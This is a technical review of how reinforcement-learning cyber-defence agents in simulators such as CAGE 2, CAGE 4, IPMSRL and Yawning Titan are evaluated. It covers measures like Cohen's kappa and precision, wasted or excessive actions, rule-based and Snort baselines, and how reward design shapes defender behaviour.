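At step 12, the defender does nothing because it has no reason to act. Under the true-state verdict, this counts as an error, even though the defender could not have seen what it missed. At step 18, it responds sensibly to the alert, but the alert is out of date. Its action, Remove, fails because it cannot evict an intruder with root access.

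Step 15 is the opposite case. The defender runs Remove on the server even though it has just inspected it and found nothing. Judged by the true state, this is correct, because the attacker got in just as the inspection ended. But a responder who did the same would have been lucky, and a defender that ran Remove on hosts at random would occasionally be marked correct too. The action also fails, because Remove takes three steps and the attacker gains root access before it finishes. An evaluator who checked the server's state at the end of the action instead of the beginning would therefore mark it wrong by the true state too.

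Judging a defender's conduct by the evidence it had is fairer than judging it by the true state, because practitioners can only act on what they know. Evaluators still need the true state to find out whether the response helped. If a defender does well by the evidence but badly by the true state, its sensors probably need more work than its policy.

But judging by evidence can reward a defender for never inspecting anything. Such a defender collects little evidence of an intrusion, so Sleep is nearly always right under the simple rule. An evaluator therefore also has to ask whether the defender should have gathered more evidence. The rule would also need a way to deal with false alerts, since treating every alert as real would lead to many needless removals.

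An evaluator can apply both yardsticks in CybORG, which can export the true state of every host. CAGE Challenge's *Wrappers* says developers may use the true state for debugging but should not give it to the defenders. The evaluator would have to save each defender's observations along with the true state. Rice and colleagues saved both for one trained defender and found that the share of its rebuilds counted as correct differed considerably between the two yardsticks.

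### Comparing agreement with chance

A defender that ignores the attacker completely can still take actions that agree with an evaluator's chosen standard 68% of the time, so that figure alone doesn't show that a defender is even moderately good.

The table shows invented counts for two defenders, each with 100 actions. Analyse and Decoy are mild actions, and Remove and Restore are strong ones. A mild action counts as right at an early stage, when the attacker only knows about a host or has scanned it, and a strong action counts as right once the attacker has user-level or root access.

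| Attacker's stage | Defender A, mild | Defender A, strong | Defender B, mild | Defender B, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 16 | 72 | 8 |
| Late | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Defender A chooses a mild action 80% of the time, whatever the stage. It agrees with the rule 64 times at the early stage and 4 times at the late stage, for a total of 68%. Chance would produce the same agreement. Since 80% of the cases are early and 80% of the actions are mild, early cases and mild actions would coincide in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and late cases and strong actions in another 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

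Defender B has the same mix of cases and the same mix of actions, so its chance level is also 68%. But it agrees with the rule 84% of the time, because it saves more of its strong actions for the late stage. A standard correction, known as Cohen's kappa, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

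For Defender A, κ = (0.68 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0. For Defender B, κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A defender that only inspected hosts would agree with the rule in 80% of these cases, almost as often as Defender B, but its κ would be 0.

The agreement expected by chance also depends on how well the defender performs. A good defender evicts intruders early and so meets fewer late-stage hosts. If 95% of its cases were early and 95% of its actions mild, chance would produce 90.5% agreement, and an observed agreement of 92% would give a κ of only about 0.16. An evaluator who compares two defenders should therefore publish the counts as well as κ.

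If the rule wrongly treats every inspection of a root-level host as a mistake, κ will include that error despite its correction for chance agreement. Unweighted κ also treats all disagreements alike, so a needless inspection counts as much as leaving an intruder in control of a server. A weighted version could count leaving the intruder more heavily, but someone would have to choose the weights.

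## Counting ineffective and excessive actions: two defenders from the CAGE 2 competition

A list of actions by attack stage does not show whether those actions changed anything on the network. In a June 2025 study, Claypoole and colleagues, from the research institute SRI and the Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research, checked this for two CAGE 2 defenders, the winning entry from Cardiffuni and the third-placed entry from Mindrake. Both usually cleared an intrusion within one or two steps. But Cardiffuni's defender spent more than half its turns on Remove, almost always when there was no intruder that Remove could delete, and both defenders often rebuilt a host when Remove would have been enough.

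### How the study measured an action's effect

Claypoole and colleagues ran each defender for 1,000 episodes in each of nine configurations, one for every combination of the competition's three attackers and three episode lengths, for a total of 540,000 turns per defender. They logged the true state of every host before and after each action. A Remove had worked if an intruder had user-level access before it and none afterwards, and it had changed nothing if the host was clean both times.

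The defender's observations alone would not have been enough for this. In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) prove for their mathematical model of the game that observations alone cannot establish the effects of a defender's actions. Two versions of the game can produce identical observations even though the same action affects the score differently in each. An evaluator therefore needs either the model or controlled experiments.

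Both sides move in the same step, so when they act on the same host, it is hard to tell which caused a change. Claypoole and colleagues attributed effects only when the two sides acted on different hosts. This avoids false credit but leaves out some of the most important moments. B-line, for example, normally escalates on a host straight after exploiting it. A defender that responds immediately acts on that host in the same step, so the method doesn't assign an effect to either side.

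The version of the simulator also matters. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), by Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, describes two bug fixes that the organisers made in August 2022, after the competition had closed. One repaired an exploit that failed on two user machines, and the other corrected a first observation that showed a scan on every host. Cardiffuni achieved its best scores on the unpatched code. Replaying its defender on the patched code tests it in a slightly different environment from the one it trained in, which could account for some wasted actions.

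### Removes that found no one to remove

About 56% of the actions by Cardiffuni's defender were Removes, but only 0.26% of its actions were Removes used against an intruder with user-level access, the only kind that Remove can evict. That is about one Remove in 215. In 100-step episodes, the defender would use Remove an average of 56 times per episode, but against a removable intruder only about once every four episodes. For Mindrake's defender, Removes used against such intruders made up 0.12% of actions.

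If these totals include the episodes against Sleep, the attacker that does nothing, a third of the turns had no intruder to find. Excluding those turns would raise Cardiffuni's figure only to 0.39%.

The reward explains most of this. Remove carries no penalty, so a defender loses nothing by trying it on a spare turn, even if it fails, and it might evict an intruder that the alerts missed. According to the developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a repaired version of the simulator, most exploits have a 95% chance of being detected, so a few go unnoticed.

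The defender also gets little feedback on a wasted Remove. According to the Alan Turing Institute, Remove always reported success in the original code, even when it evicted no one. The defender's next observation shows only that it used Remove on that host.

A score of zero against Sleep therefore shows that a defender doesn't rebuild machines on a quiet network, but not that it leaves them alone. A defender that ran Remove on a healthy host at every step would also score zero. Because the defenders never used Restore, Kiely and colleagues took the score to mean that they recognised there was no threat, but it is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

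The logs also cast doubt on Kiely and colleagues' description of the winning defender as one that inspected hosts and removed intruders early. The defender used Remove often, but Claypoole and colleagues' figures suggest that successful removals were rare.

The 0.26% figure measures how often a Remove was useful, which depends partly on how many removable intruders there were. If decoys stop most exploits and Restore deals with many of the rest, even a perfect defender will have few chances to use Remove well. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the defender overlooked hundreds of intruders. To judge whether it missed intruders, an evaluator would need the share of user-level intrusions that it evicted before they escalated. The short clearing times suggest that it didn't leave many intruders in place for long.

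### What the same habit would cost on a live network

Needless Removes would do more harm on a live network, though how much depends on what the action does there. Sophos' *Automated response*, a manual for a commercial security product, warns that automatically suspending or killing processes can impair a machine. It strongly recommends dry runs before turning on such responses in a working environment. A defender that guessed at the same rate as Cardiffuni's could stop a database or a backup many times a day.

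A more careful version of Remove would be less dangerous. In CAGE 4, Remove tries to stop only the processes that monitoring has flagged as malicious. If a live system worked the same way, a Remove on a host with no alerts would stop nothing. The damage would then come from false alerts, which would lead the defender to kill legitimate processes.

Even harmless Removes would take up time. In CAGE 4, where each Remove takes three steps, 56 of them would occupy a defender for 168 steps. The tutorial for that simulator, CAGE Challenge's *4 Remove*, advises confirming that an intruder is present before using the action and says that Analyse gives better proof than monitoring. A human reviewer would also have to read more than 200 log entries for each Remove that mattered.

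### When a rebuild is more than the situation needs

The two defenders used about 65 to 70% of their Restores on hosts where the intruder had only user-level access. Claypoole and colleagues point out that a Remove would have been enough there, so these Restores were excessive judged by the true state. Whether they were unreasonable depends on whether the defender could have known how much access the intruder had.

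A defender in CAGE 2 cannot tell from an alert whether an attacker has user-level or root access to a host. The Alan Turing Institute's guide lists five patterns that the defender can see for a host, none of which distinguishes between the two levels: no activity, a scan, an exploit on the previous turn, an exploit on an earlier turn, and a Remove that the defender has used.

The defender could use Analyse to find out more, but accounts differ on how much this reveals. In Hammar and colleagues' model, Analyse shows the host's true state. Le and Stadler (2025) also worked from the game's source code in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*. In their model, Analyse can show that an attacker has escalated, but before then it returns the same result whether the intruder came in through a service with ordinary rights or one with root rights.

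Exploiting a service that runs with root rights gives the intruder a session that Remove cannot delete, even if the intruder has not yet escalated. Le and Stadler list 24 services on the 11 hosts they model. An exploit gives root-level access on 16 of these services, ordinary access on five and no access on three. On six of the hosts, including the operational server, no service gives ordinary access, so Remove would never evict an intruder there. The Alan Turing Institute's tables match Le and Stadler's on this point for five of the six hosts, but differ on some of the Windows machines.

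Le and Stadler's account is more detailed, and Hammar and colleagues describe their model as one of several possible levels of abstraction. If Le and Stadler are right, a defender that inspects a host immediately after an exploit could not tell whether Remove would work, but it could still learn from experience which hosts usually need a Restore.

The count of excessive rebuilds also depends on how the logs label these root-level sessions. If the logs labelled a host as user-level until the attacker escalated, Remove would have failed in some of the cases where a rebuild was counted as excessive. Such labelling seems unlikely, because Claypoole and colleagues separately counted exploits that would give privileged access directly.

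### Restore or Remove under uncertainty

A simplified example shows why a defender trained on the CAGE 2 reward might choose Restore. An alert shows an exploit on a host, and the attacker will escalate on its next move. The defender's action takes effect first, as in Le and Stadler's model. The defender can use Restore immediately, or it can try Remove, check with Analyse on the next turn, and use Restore on the third turn if the intruder is still there. The table shows the points the defender loses over those three turns. For each step that the attacker has root access, CAGE 2 deducts 1 point for a server and 0.1 for an office computer.

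| Host | Intruder's session | Restore immediately | Try Remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | User-level | 1 | 0 |
| Server | Root-level | 1 | 3 |
| Office computer | User-level | 1 | 0 |
| Office computer | Root-level | 1 | 1.2 |

If p is the probability that the session is user-level, trying Remove first on a server loses 3 × (1 − p) points on average. This is less than the 1 point that Restore loses only if p is above two thirds. On an office computer, the average loss is 1.2 × (1 − p), so Remove is better whenever p is above one sixth.

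The attacker had user-level access on 65 to 70% of the hosts the defenders restored, which is very close to the threshold for a server. At that share, an immediate Restore and a Remove score about the same, so the defender has little reason to prefer Remove, the gentler action. But the figure covers all restored hosts, and the share for servers alone may have been different.

The example also leaves out two things that could change the choice. An intruder with root access may move to another host while the defender is checking, which favours Restore. But Restore deletes any decoys on the host, and the defender has to use more turns to replace them.

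The order of play could matter even more. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, if the attacker escalates on a host in the same step as the defender acts there, the escalation overrides Remove but not Restore. Remove would therefore fail even against a user-level intruder who escalated immediately. Claypoole and colleagues could test this by returning the simulator to the moment before each Restore, substituting a Remove, and letting the episode continue.

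A defender may reduce its uncertainty by keeping track of past events. Le and Stadler built a defender that keeps many guesses about the true state of the network. It runs each guess forward through the simulator and discards those that would have produced a different observation from the one it received. Over 100 steps against Meander, it averaged −11.56, compared with −16.6 for Cardiffuni's entry. Against B-line the improvement was smaller, from −13.76 to −12.82. This suggests that Cardiffuni's defender could have made better use of its observations. But Le and Stadler's method relies on a simulator that behaves like the real attacker, which a defender on a live network would not have. They also do not report whether their defender used Restore less often.

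Rebuilding a server immediately therefore seems defensible given the evidence available to a defender in CAGE 2, but rebuilding an office computer is harder to justify unless the intruder is about to reach a server. On a real machine, a responder can usually check which account a suspicious process runs under, although an intruder with root access may be able to hide this. A defender that learned in CAGE 2 to rebuild when in doubt may keep doing so on a live network, where a quick check could often resolve the doubt.

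### Why decoys worked so well

Decoys were much more effective than Removes. Claypoole and colleagues found that decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly. This helps explain why so many restored hosts had only a user-level intruder. If decoys blocked a smaller share of the other exploits, most intruders that got through would have had user-level access.

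An exploit aimed at a decoy fails. The host Enterprise 0 has one real service and room for four decoys, so with all four set up, an attacker choosing at random would pick a decoy four times out of five. The scripted attackers are programmed to favour some choices over others, so the actual odds differ. Kiely and colleagues add that setting up a decoy takes the defender one step, while the attacker usually needs at least two to detect that the service is fake.

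The fixed network makes decoys easier to place. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the attacker goes from a user machine to Enterprise 0 or Enterprise 1, then to Enterprise 2, and then to the operational server. A defender can learn this route over thousands of episodes and concentrate its decoys along it.

Some of the defenders' preferences may come from quirks in the code. Kiely and colleagues noticed that Cardiffuni's defender favoured a decoy called Femitter, which imitates a file-transfer service. One likely reason is that Femitter is the only decoy that works on Enterprise 1 and Enterprise 2. But in *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) describe a bug that makes it impossible to remove a Femitter decoy from a host. If the decoy survives a Restore, it is more useful than the others, which the defender has to replace. Emerson and colleagues think the bugs they found probably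 influenced defenders' strategies, but they do not link this preference to the Femitter bug.

Real attackers would probably adapt better than scripted ones. They can compare a service with others they have seen, or avoid a machine that offers an unlikely combination of services. The 94% figure is evidence that decoys stop scripted attackers on a familiar network, but it may be much too high for human intruders.

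### CAGE 2's unrealistic features and CAGE 4's remedies

Claypoole and colleagues also question how realistic CAGE 2 is, and say CAGE 4 addresses some of their concerns. The table lists the rule differences most relevant to the two defenders' habits.

| CAGE 2 | CAGE 4 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Remove takes one step and carries no penalty. | Remove takes three steps, and the defender cannot cancel it. | The published rules still list no penalty for using it on a healthy host. |
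| Restore costs 1 point, whoever is using the host. | Restore takes five steps, and the team loses points if users cannot work. | Rebuilding takes the same time on every host. |
| In Le and Stadler's model, only real attacks set off alarms. | Users' ordinary work sometimes sets off false alerts. | Users doing the same kind of work all have the same 1% chance of a false alert. |
| The attacker has no action for detecting decoys. | The attacker can test for decoys, but it misses half of them and has a 10% chance of a false positive. | The defender's decoys still cost no points. |
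| The defender cannot block traffic. | The defender can block traffic between zones. | It cannot block a single attacker's address without cutting off legitimate traffic too. |
| The hosts and the routes between them stay the same. | The number of hosts and their services vary between episodes. | The zones stay the same. |

These changes should discourage both habits, because an intruder elsewhere can escalate while the defender carries out a useless Remove, and a needless rebuild can lose far more than 1 point. A defender trained under these rules has more reason to check that a host needs attention before acting on it.

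Some of the feedback is still misleading. CAGE Challenge's tutorial shows that Remove gives the same success message as after a real eviction even when a root-level intruder is still on the host, because it deletes only user-level sessions and counts as successful when there are none. Similarly, Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts the point for Restore even when it discards the order because the defender is still busy.

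## Learned defenders against a rule-based defender written from NIST guidance

Researchers can also program a defender to follow guidance and compare its score with a learned defender's. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, using seven rules they developed with a security expert. The rule-based defender scored higher than all four learned defenders when alerts were reliable, but lower than three of them when alerts were poor.

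### The simulator and the seven rules

The comparison took place in IPMSRL, a simulator of the control system that runs a ship's machinery. Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*. Its critical nodes represent the propulsion system and the chilled-water plants. The attacker starts on a less important node, such as an operator's console, and spreads to its neighbours. Each infected node can infect others independently, so a delay early on can lead to many more infections.

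The defender takes one action per step. Contain takes a node out of operation so the infection cannot spread from it, Eradicate removes the infection, and Recover puts the node back into operation. The defender can also wait, and on critical nodes it can only recover or wait. An episode ends when the defender has removed every infection, when the attacker has compromised all the critical nodes, or after 50 steps.

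The rule-based defender works down this list and takes the first action that applies:

1. Contain a node that has an alert and is connected to a critical node.
2. Recover a critical node that is offline.
3. Contain any other node that has an alert.
4. Eradicate the infection on a node that has an alert and is connected to a critical node.
5. Eradicate the infection on any other node that has an alert.
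6. Recover a contained node.
7. Wait.

Wilson and colleagues write that this logic is based on "NIST SP-600-61", a misprint for SP 800-61. They give the correct number elsewhere in the paper, and their reference list cites revision 2, the guide by Cichonski and colleagues.

### Action masking and curriculum learning

The learned defenders all use PPO. Wilson and colleagues trained one without any help and others with one or both of two techniques.

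Action masking stops a defender from choosing certain actions in certain situations. At each step, the defender's neural network gives every action a score, z, and the program converts these scores into probabilities. Masking adds a number, m, to each score before the conversion:

probability of action a = exp(z_a + m_a) / sum of exp(z_b + m_b) over all actions b

m is 0 for an allowed action and a very large negative number for a forbidden one, which makes the forbidden action's probability practically zero. If three actions have equal scores, the defender chooses each a third of the time. If a mask forbids one, the defender chooses each of the other two half the time.

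A security expert also advised on the masks, which forbid:

- Contain and Eradicate on a node without an alert
- Contain on a node that the defender has already contained
- Eradicate and Recover on a node that the defender has not contained
- any action on a node where another action is still in progress
- Recover on a critical node that is online

The masks have to stay in place after training, because the defender hasn't learned what to do without them.

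Curriculum learning starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder as training goes on. Wilson and colleagues moved the defender from the easy setting to the medium one after 850,000 steps and to the hard one after 1.7 million. The defender learned faster with masks, so they made these changes at 250,000 and 750,000 steps instead.

### How the defenders scored

In the easy setting, every infection sets off an alert immediately, there are no false alerts, and every action works. In the hard setting, each infected node has a 75% chance of setting off an alert at each step, and each node has a 3% chance of a false alert. Alerts about the early stages of an attack arrive up to two steps late, and a quarter of the defender's actions fail. The medium setting is in between, with a 1% chance of a false alert and a 10% chance that an action fails.

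The table shows mean rewards per episode. The figures for the rules are averages over 10,000 episodes, and those for the learned defenders come from four training runs each. The two curriculum defenders finish training in the hard setting, so each has only one score.

| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| PPO alone | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
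| PPO with masking | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| PPO with a curriculum | – | – | −0.569 |
| PPO with both | – | – | 0.137 |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the rules did badly in the hard setting because they have no way to recognise a false alert. A rough calculation supports this. The rule-based defender responds to a false alert by containing, eradicating and recovering a healthy node, which takes four steps on average if a quarter of its actions fail. Each healthy node has a false alert about once every 33 steps, so about nine nodes would be enough to keep the defender busy at every step, even with no attacker. In the medium setting, it would take about 31 nodes.

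The order of the rules makes this worse. Containing nodes comes before eradicating infections, and recovering ordinary nodes comes after both. If alerts keep arriving, the defender takes more and more nodes out of operation and rarely restores them.

These results are from 2024, and Wilson and colleagues say IPMSRL needs more work before it can represent a real system. Related research has since moved towards defenders that work on unfamiliar networks. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a joint programme by British, American and Canadian defence agencies that aims for fully autonomous defence. Nyberg and colleagues have tested learned defenders on virtual machines.

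### What a higher score shows

A learned defender could outscore the rule-based one by ignoring the guidance, for example by putting nodes back into operation without cleaning them, or by following the guidance and prioritising alerts better. Wilson and colleagues think the learned defenders may have become better at prioritising alerts, but a mean reward isn't enough to confirm this.

The masks prevented the best defender from containing a node without an alert, and from eradicating or recovering a node before containing it, so it didn't win by breaking those parts of the sequence. But it could still go straight from Contain to Recover. This would be sensible if the alert was false and the defender had good reason to think so, but bad practice if the node was infected. The defender trained with only a curriculum had no masks, so it could have departed from the sequence in many more ways.

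A log of actions, alerts and true states would show how often the learned defender's action differed from the one the rules prescribed, and whether it skipped Eradicate mostly on healthy nodes.

Defenders can win consistently while still taking unnecessary actions. In an earlier experiment, Wilson and colleagues trained two groups of defenders with different rewards, and both groups won almost every episode. One group took about three steps to win, while the other took about ten because its reward did not discourage unnecessary actions. On a ship, those extra actions could needlessly interrupt working equipment several times.

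### Whether the rules represent the guidance

The rules are right to follow NIST's general sequence of containment, eradication and recovery, and to deal first with nodes close to critical equipment. But they leave out verification. Cichonski and colleagues expect a team to confirm that an incident has occurred, whereas the rule-based defender contains a node at the first alert.

Suppose one node in 20 is infected in the hard setting. Ignoring delays, the probability that a node with a single alert is infected is

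(0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 57%

If the defender waited for alerts at two steps in a row, and the alerts were independent, the figure would rise to about 97%. Waiting might not always be worthwhile, because it would give a real infection more time to spread. But a rule-based defender that waited for a second alert on less important nodes would follow the guidance more closely, and it might also score much better. A learned defender that had discovered this tactic would have beaten the seven rules by acting more like a competent responder.

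The rules also treat containment as a single action, although under the guidance, teams should choose between several strategies and weigh the loss of service. Better rules could not have fixed this, because the simulator offers only one way to contain a node. Loss of service matters a lot on a ship, where taking a console out of operation may stop the crew from controlling the engines. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024) raises a similar concern about vehicles, where a response that helps one system may harm another.

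Wilson and colleagues call their rule-based defender basic and used it because they had no security experts playing the game. Their results show that learned defenders can beat one simple version of the guidance when alerts are unreliable, which is a much weaker finding than beating a team that follows the guidance. The masks complicate the comparison further, because the best learned defender also relied on rules that an expert helped to write.

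### A commercial-style baseline: Snort

Evaluators can instead compare a learned defender with software that security teams already use. In his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) made this comparison with Snort, a program that inspects network traffic and can drop packets that look malicious. He describes Snort as a de facto industry standard.

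Hammar's defender monitors Snort alerts and learns when to take the next step in a fixed sequence of responses. In one experiment, the sequence has seven steps, starting with revoking user certificates and blocking suspicious addresses and ending with blocking all incoming traffic. Hammar trained it in a simulator and tested it on a virtual copy of the network, where real programs carried out the attacks and responses.

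Hammar compared the learned defender with two simple baselines. One took the next response whenever there was any alert. The other was Snort with its own settings for dropping traffic, and Hammar counted every 100 packets it dropped as one response. The learned defender scored better than both. Snort blocked the least traffic from legitimate users, but let through too much of the attacker's traffic to stop the intrusion.

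Snort has an advantage over the seven IPMSRL rules as a benchmark because people rely on it in practice. But it is only one tool in one configuration, and a security team would normally tune it and have analysts who could revoke certificates or close the gateway. The exchange rate of 100 packets per response is also arbitrary, so a different rate could change Snort's score even if it behaved the same way.

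Responding to every alert is an even weaker baseline, because legitimate users set off alerts too. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the learned defender usually acted after more than about 130 alerts. An analyst could have written that rule, so some of the learned defender's advantage may come from a better threshold. In simulation, Hammar also tested it against a stronger baseline, a standard change-detection method with a threshold he had tuned, and the learned defender beat that as well.

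### Building expert rules into a learned defender

Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) built H-MARL Expert, a defender for CAGE 4 that uses a rule to choose the type of response and learned policies to choose the details. They describe it in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, a short version of which appeared at a conference in 2025.

The rule checks for indicators of compromise, which are signs that an intruder has reached a host. If the defender has found any in its part of the network, a Recover policy chooses a host and either Remove or Restore. Otherwise, an Investigate policy chooses between Analyse and Decoy. Each policy has fewer actions to learn than a single policy that handles everything.

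Singh and colleagues also give the defender better information. It remembers alerts until it has dealt with them, and it records which malicious files the Analyse action finds and which hosts connect to decoys. It ranks files with root access as most urgent, then files with user-level access, then contact with decoys. In a test with an ordinary learned defender, remembering alerts improved the reward by 12%, adding file information improved it by a further 42%, and adding decoy information by another 11%.

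H-MARL Expert averaged −129.53, compared with about −180 for a single learned policy that had the same information, which suggests that the rule itself helped. H-MARL Expert also had the best score against three other attackers, which were stealthier, more aggressive or more focused on disrupting the operational service.

The rule only partly matches incident-response guidance, though. Under it, the defender recovers a host as soon as it finds an indicator of compromise, to limit the damage. CISA advises investigating more widely first, but H-MARL Expert stops investigating its zones until it has dealt with the host it knows about. Recovering this early doesn't hurt the defender against CAGE 4's standard attacker. Singh and colleagues say the rule reflects well-established practice, but they cite no incident-response guide.

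The researchers also had trouble writing a rule for blocking traffic. They made H-MARL Expert choose traffic control 25% of the time when it had found no indicators, but training became unstable. H-MARL Meta, which learns when to use each policy, did better. When the researchers removed the penalty for interrupting users, H-MARL Expert performed well again, and the defenders blocked traffic four times as often. The difficulty seems to come from the trade-off between security and service, which the written guidance also leaves to a team's judgement.

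### Measures that an operator can interpret

Singh and colleagues argue that a single reward tells security staff little, so they also report measures based on the true state of the network. A host is clean if the attacker has no presence on it. Time to recover is the average number of consecutive steps that a host stays compromised. A recovery is useful if the defender uses it on an infected host and wasted if the host is clean. Precision is the share of recoveries that are useful:

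precision = useful recoveries / (useful recoveries + wasted recoveries)

The table gives averages over 100 episodes of 500 steps. H-MARL Collective learns its top-level and lower-level policies at the same time.

| Defender | Reward | Clean hosts | Time to recover | Useful recoveries | Wasted recoveries | Precision | Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | 81% | 44.76 | 6.07 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
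| H-MARL Meta | −181.62 | 77% | 62.63 | 5.79 | 3.74 | 0.61 | 1.14 |
| H-MARL Collective | −255.56 | 85% | 35.52 | 3.41 | 5.79 | 0.37 | 1.93 |
| Single policy | −180 | 77% | 56.08 | 10.45 | 27.99 | 0.27 | 1.54 |

H-MARL Meta and the single policy have almost the same reward, but the single policy wastes about 28 recoveries per episode while H-MARL Meta wastes fewer than four, a difference an operator would probably care about. H-MARL Collective has the worst reward even though it keeps the most hosts clean and recovers them fastest. It also has the most Impacts on the operational service, which suggests that the choice of hosts to protect can matter more than the number protected.

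Precision has some of the same weaknesses as the measures in earlier studies. It counts a Restore as useful even if Remove would have been enough, and a Remove as useful even if a root-level intruder survives it. It also ignores intrusions the defender never deals with. A defender that recovered one infected host and left 20 others infected would have a perfect precision of 1. H-MARL Expert's 0.73 should therefore be read alongside its time to recover of about 45 steps, many times longer than the six steps the attacker needs to exploit a host and gain root access.

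## How the training reward changes a defender's conduct: experiments at the Alan Turing Institute

The Remove action carries no penalty in CAGE 2, and the winning defender used it on most of its turns. A different reward might have produced better conduct. Bates and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested how much the reward affects a defender's conduct, and presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They trained defenders on five rewards, then compared how many hosts the attacker compromised and which actions the defenders used.

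The Alan Turing Institute researchers conclude that simple rewards produce defenders that protect the network better and use costly actions sparingly, even when those actions carry no penalty. Their results in a very simple simulator support the first claim. The second is doubtful because the defenders they describe as sparing still rebuilt a machine on about two-thirds of steps.

### Dense and sparse rewards

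Under a dense reward, a defender gains or loses points for many events and actions, so it gets feedback on most steps. Under a sparse reward, it gains or loses points only in one or two situations the designer has chosen.

Dense rewards usually speed up learning. But the designer has to assign relative weights to unlike things, such as a rebuild and an intruder on an office computer, and the defender will learn to act on those weights even if they are wrong. A sparse reward requires fewer such judgements, but a defender that seldom reaches the situation that triggers the reward has little to learn from.

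The labels "sparse" and "dense" are imprecise. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, the same three researchers called the CAGE 2 reward sparse because the penalties come only when something goes wrong. In the 2026 paper, they call it dense because it combines many penalties. The table shows the rewards they compared.

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|
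| Sparse positive | +1 if no host is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every host is compromised | −1 if the attacker carries out an Impact on the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised host | Not used |
| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised host, −0.5 for a Restore, −0.25 for a decoy | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

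### A network reduced to dots and lines

Yawning Titan is a simulator from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, describe its network as a set of connected hosts with no operating systems, users or passwords. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which compares several simulators, notes that all the hosts are the same type. An intruder either controls a host or doesn't, so there is no difference between user-level and root access.

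The chance that an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's skill, s, and the host's vulnerability, v, both of which run from 0 to 1:

chance of success = s² / (s + 1 − v)

If both are 0.5, the chance is 0.25 / 1, or 25%. If both are 1, the attack always works. Bates and colleagues set every host's vulnerability to 1 and made all attacks succeed. They arranged the hosts in a line. The attacker always enters at the same host, attacks on 90% of steps and does nothing on the rest. The defender can scan the network or restore a host, and in the extended version of the game it can also place a decoy.

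### What happens within a step

Both sides act in every step, but the simulator calculates the reward only at the end of the step. If the attacker takes over a host and the defender cleans it in the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. The defender's next observation doesn't show the intrusion either.

Bates and colleagues therefore count compromised hosts twice, once during the step and once at its end, and take the larger number:

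ground-truth score = max(compromised hosts within the step, compromised hosts at the end)

In their example, the attacker holds three hosts after its move and the defender then cleans one, leaving two. The score is max(3, 2) = 3, whereas a count at the end of the step would give 2. They average the score over all steps, and lower is better.

When the attacker moved first, defenders trained on the sparse positive reward earned the maximum of 100 points in 100 steps, even though the attacker had taken over a host in about 90 of those steps and the ground-truth score was 0.90. No defender could have done better, because the attacker always acted before the defender and its move never failed.

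The researchers also report conditional value at risk, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Suppose a defender plays 100 episodes. In 95 of them, the attacker holds one host on average, and in the other five it holds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The overall mean is 1.25, which looks safe, but the conditional value at risk is (2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10) / 5 = 6.

### Results in Yawning Titan

Bates and colleagues used networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 hosts. They trained 25 defenders for each combination of reward, network size and order of play, then tested each defender in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. In one set of experiments the attacker moved first in every step, and in another the defender did. In a third set the order alternated, so the attacker sometimes had two moves in a row.

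The table gives averages over all network sizes for defenders that were trained with PPO and could place decoys. Restores are counted per 100 steps, and nearly all the remaining actions were decoys.

| Reward | Attacker first: score | Attacker first: Restores | Defender first: score | Defender first: Restores | Alternating: score | Alternating: Restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.6 | 6.91 | 59 |
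| Sparse negative | 9.31 | 68 | 9.01 | 43 | 12.54 | 82 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 100 | 0.61 | 33 | 4.50 | 74 |
| Dense negative | 4.13 | 88 | 2.98 | 60 | 11.75 | 89 |
| Complex dense negative | 5.65 | 81 | 3.99 | 41 | 13.24 | 81 |

The two rewards that give a point for a clean network did best in every order, and they had better worst cases than the dense rewards. The sparse negative reward did badly. A defender can learn from it only when the attacker controls the whole network, so the feedback disappears as the defender improves.

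The action counts are less reassuring, because when the attacker moved first, the best defenders used Restore on every step. The attacker always enters at the same host, so the perfect policy in this game is to rebuild that host continually, which on a real network would leave the machine unusable. The defender doesn't need any evidence of an intrusion to do this, and couldn't get any, because each intrusion begins and ends between two observations. The rebuild was unnecessary on about ten steps per episode, when the attacker did nothing.

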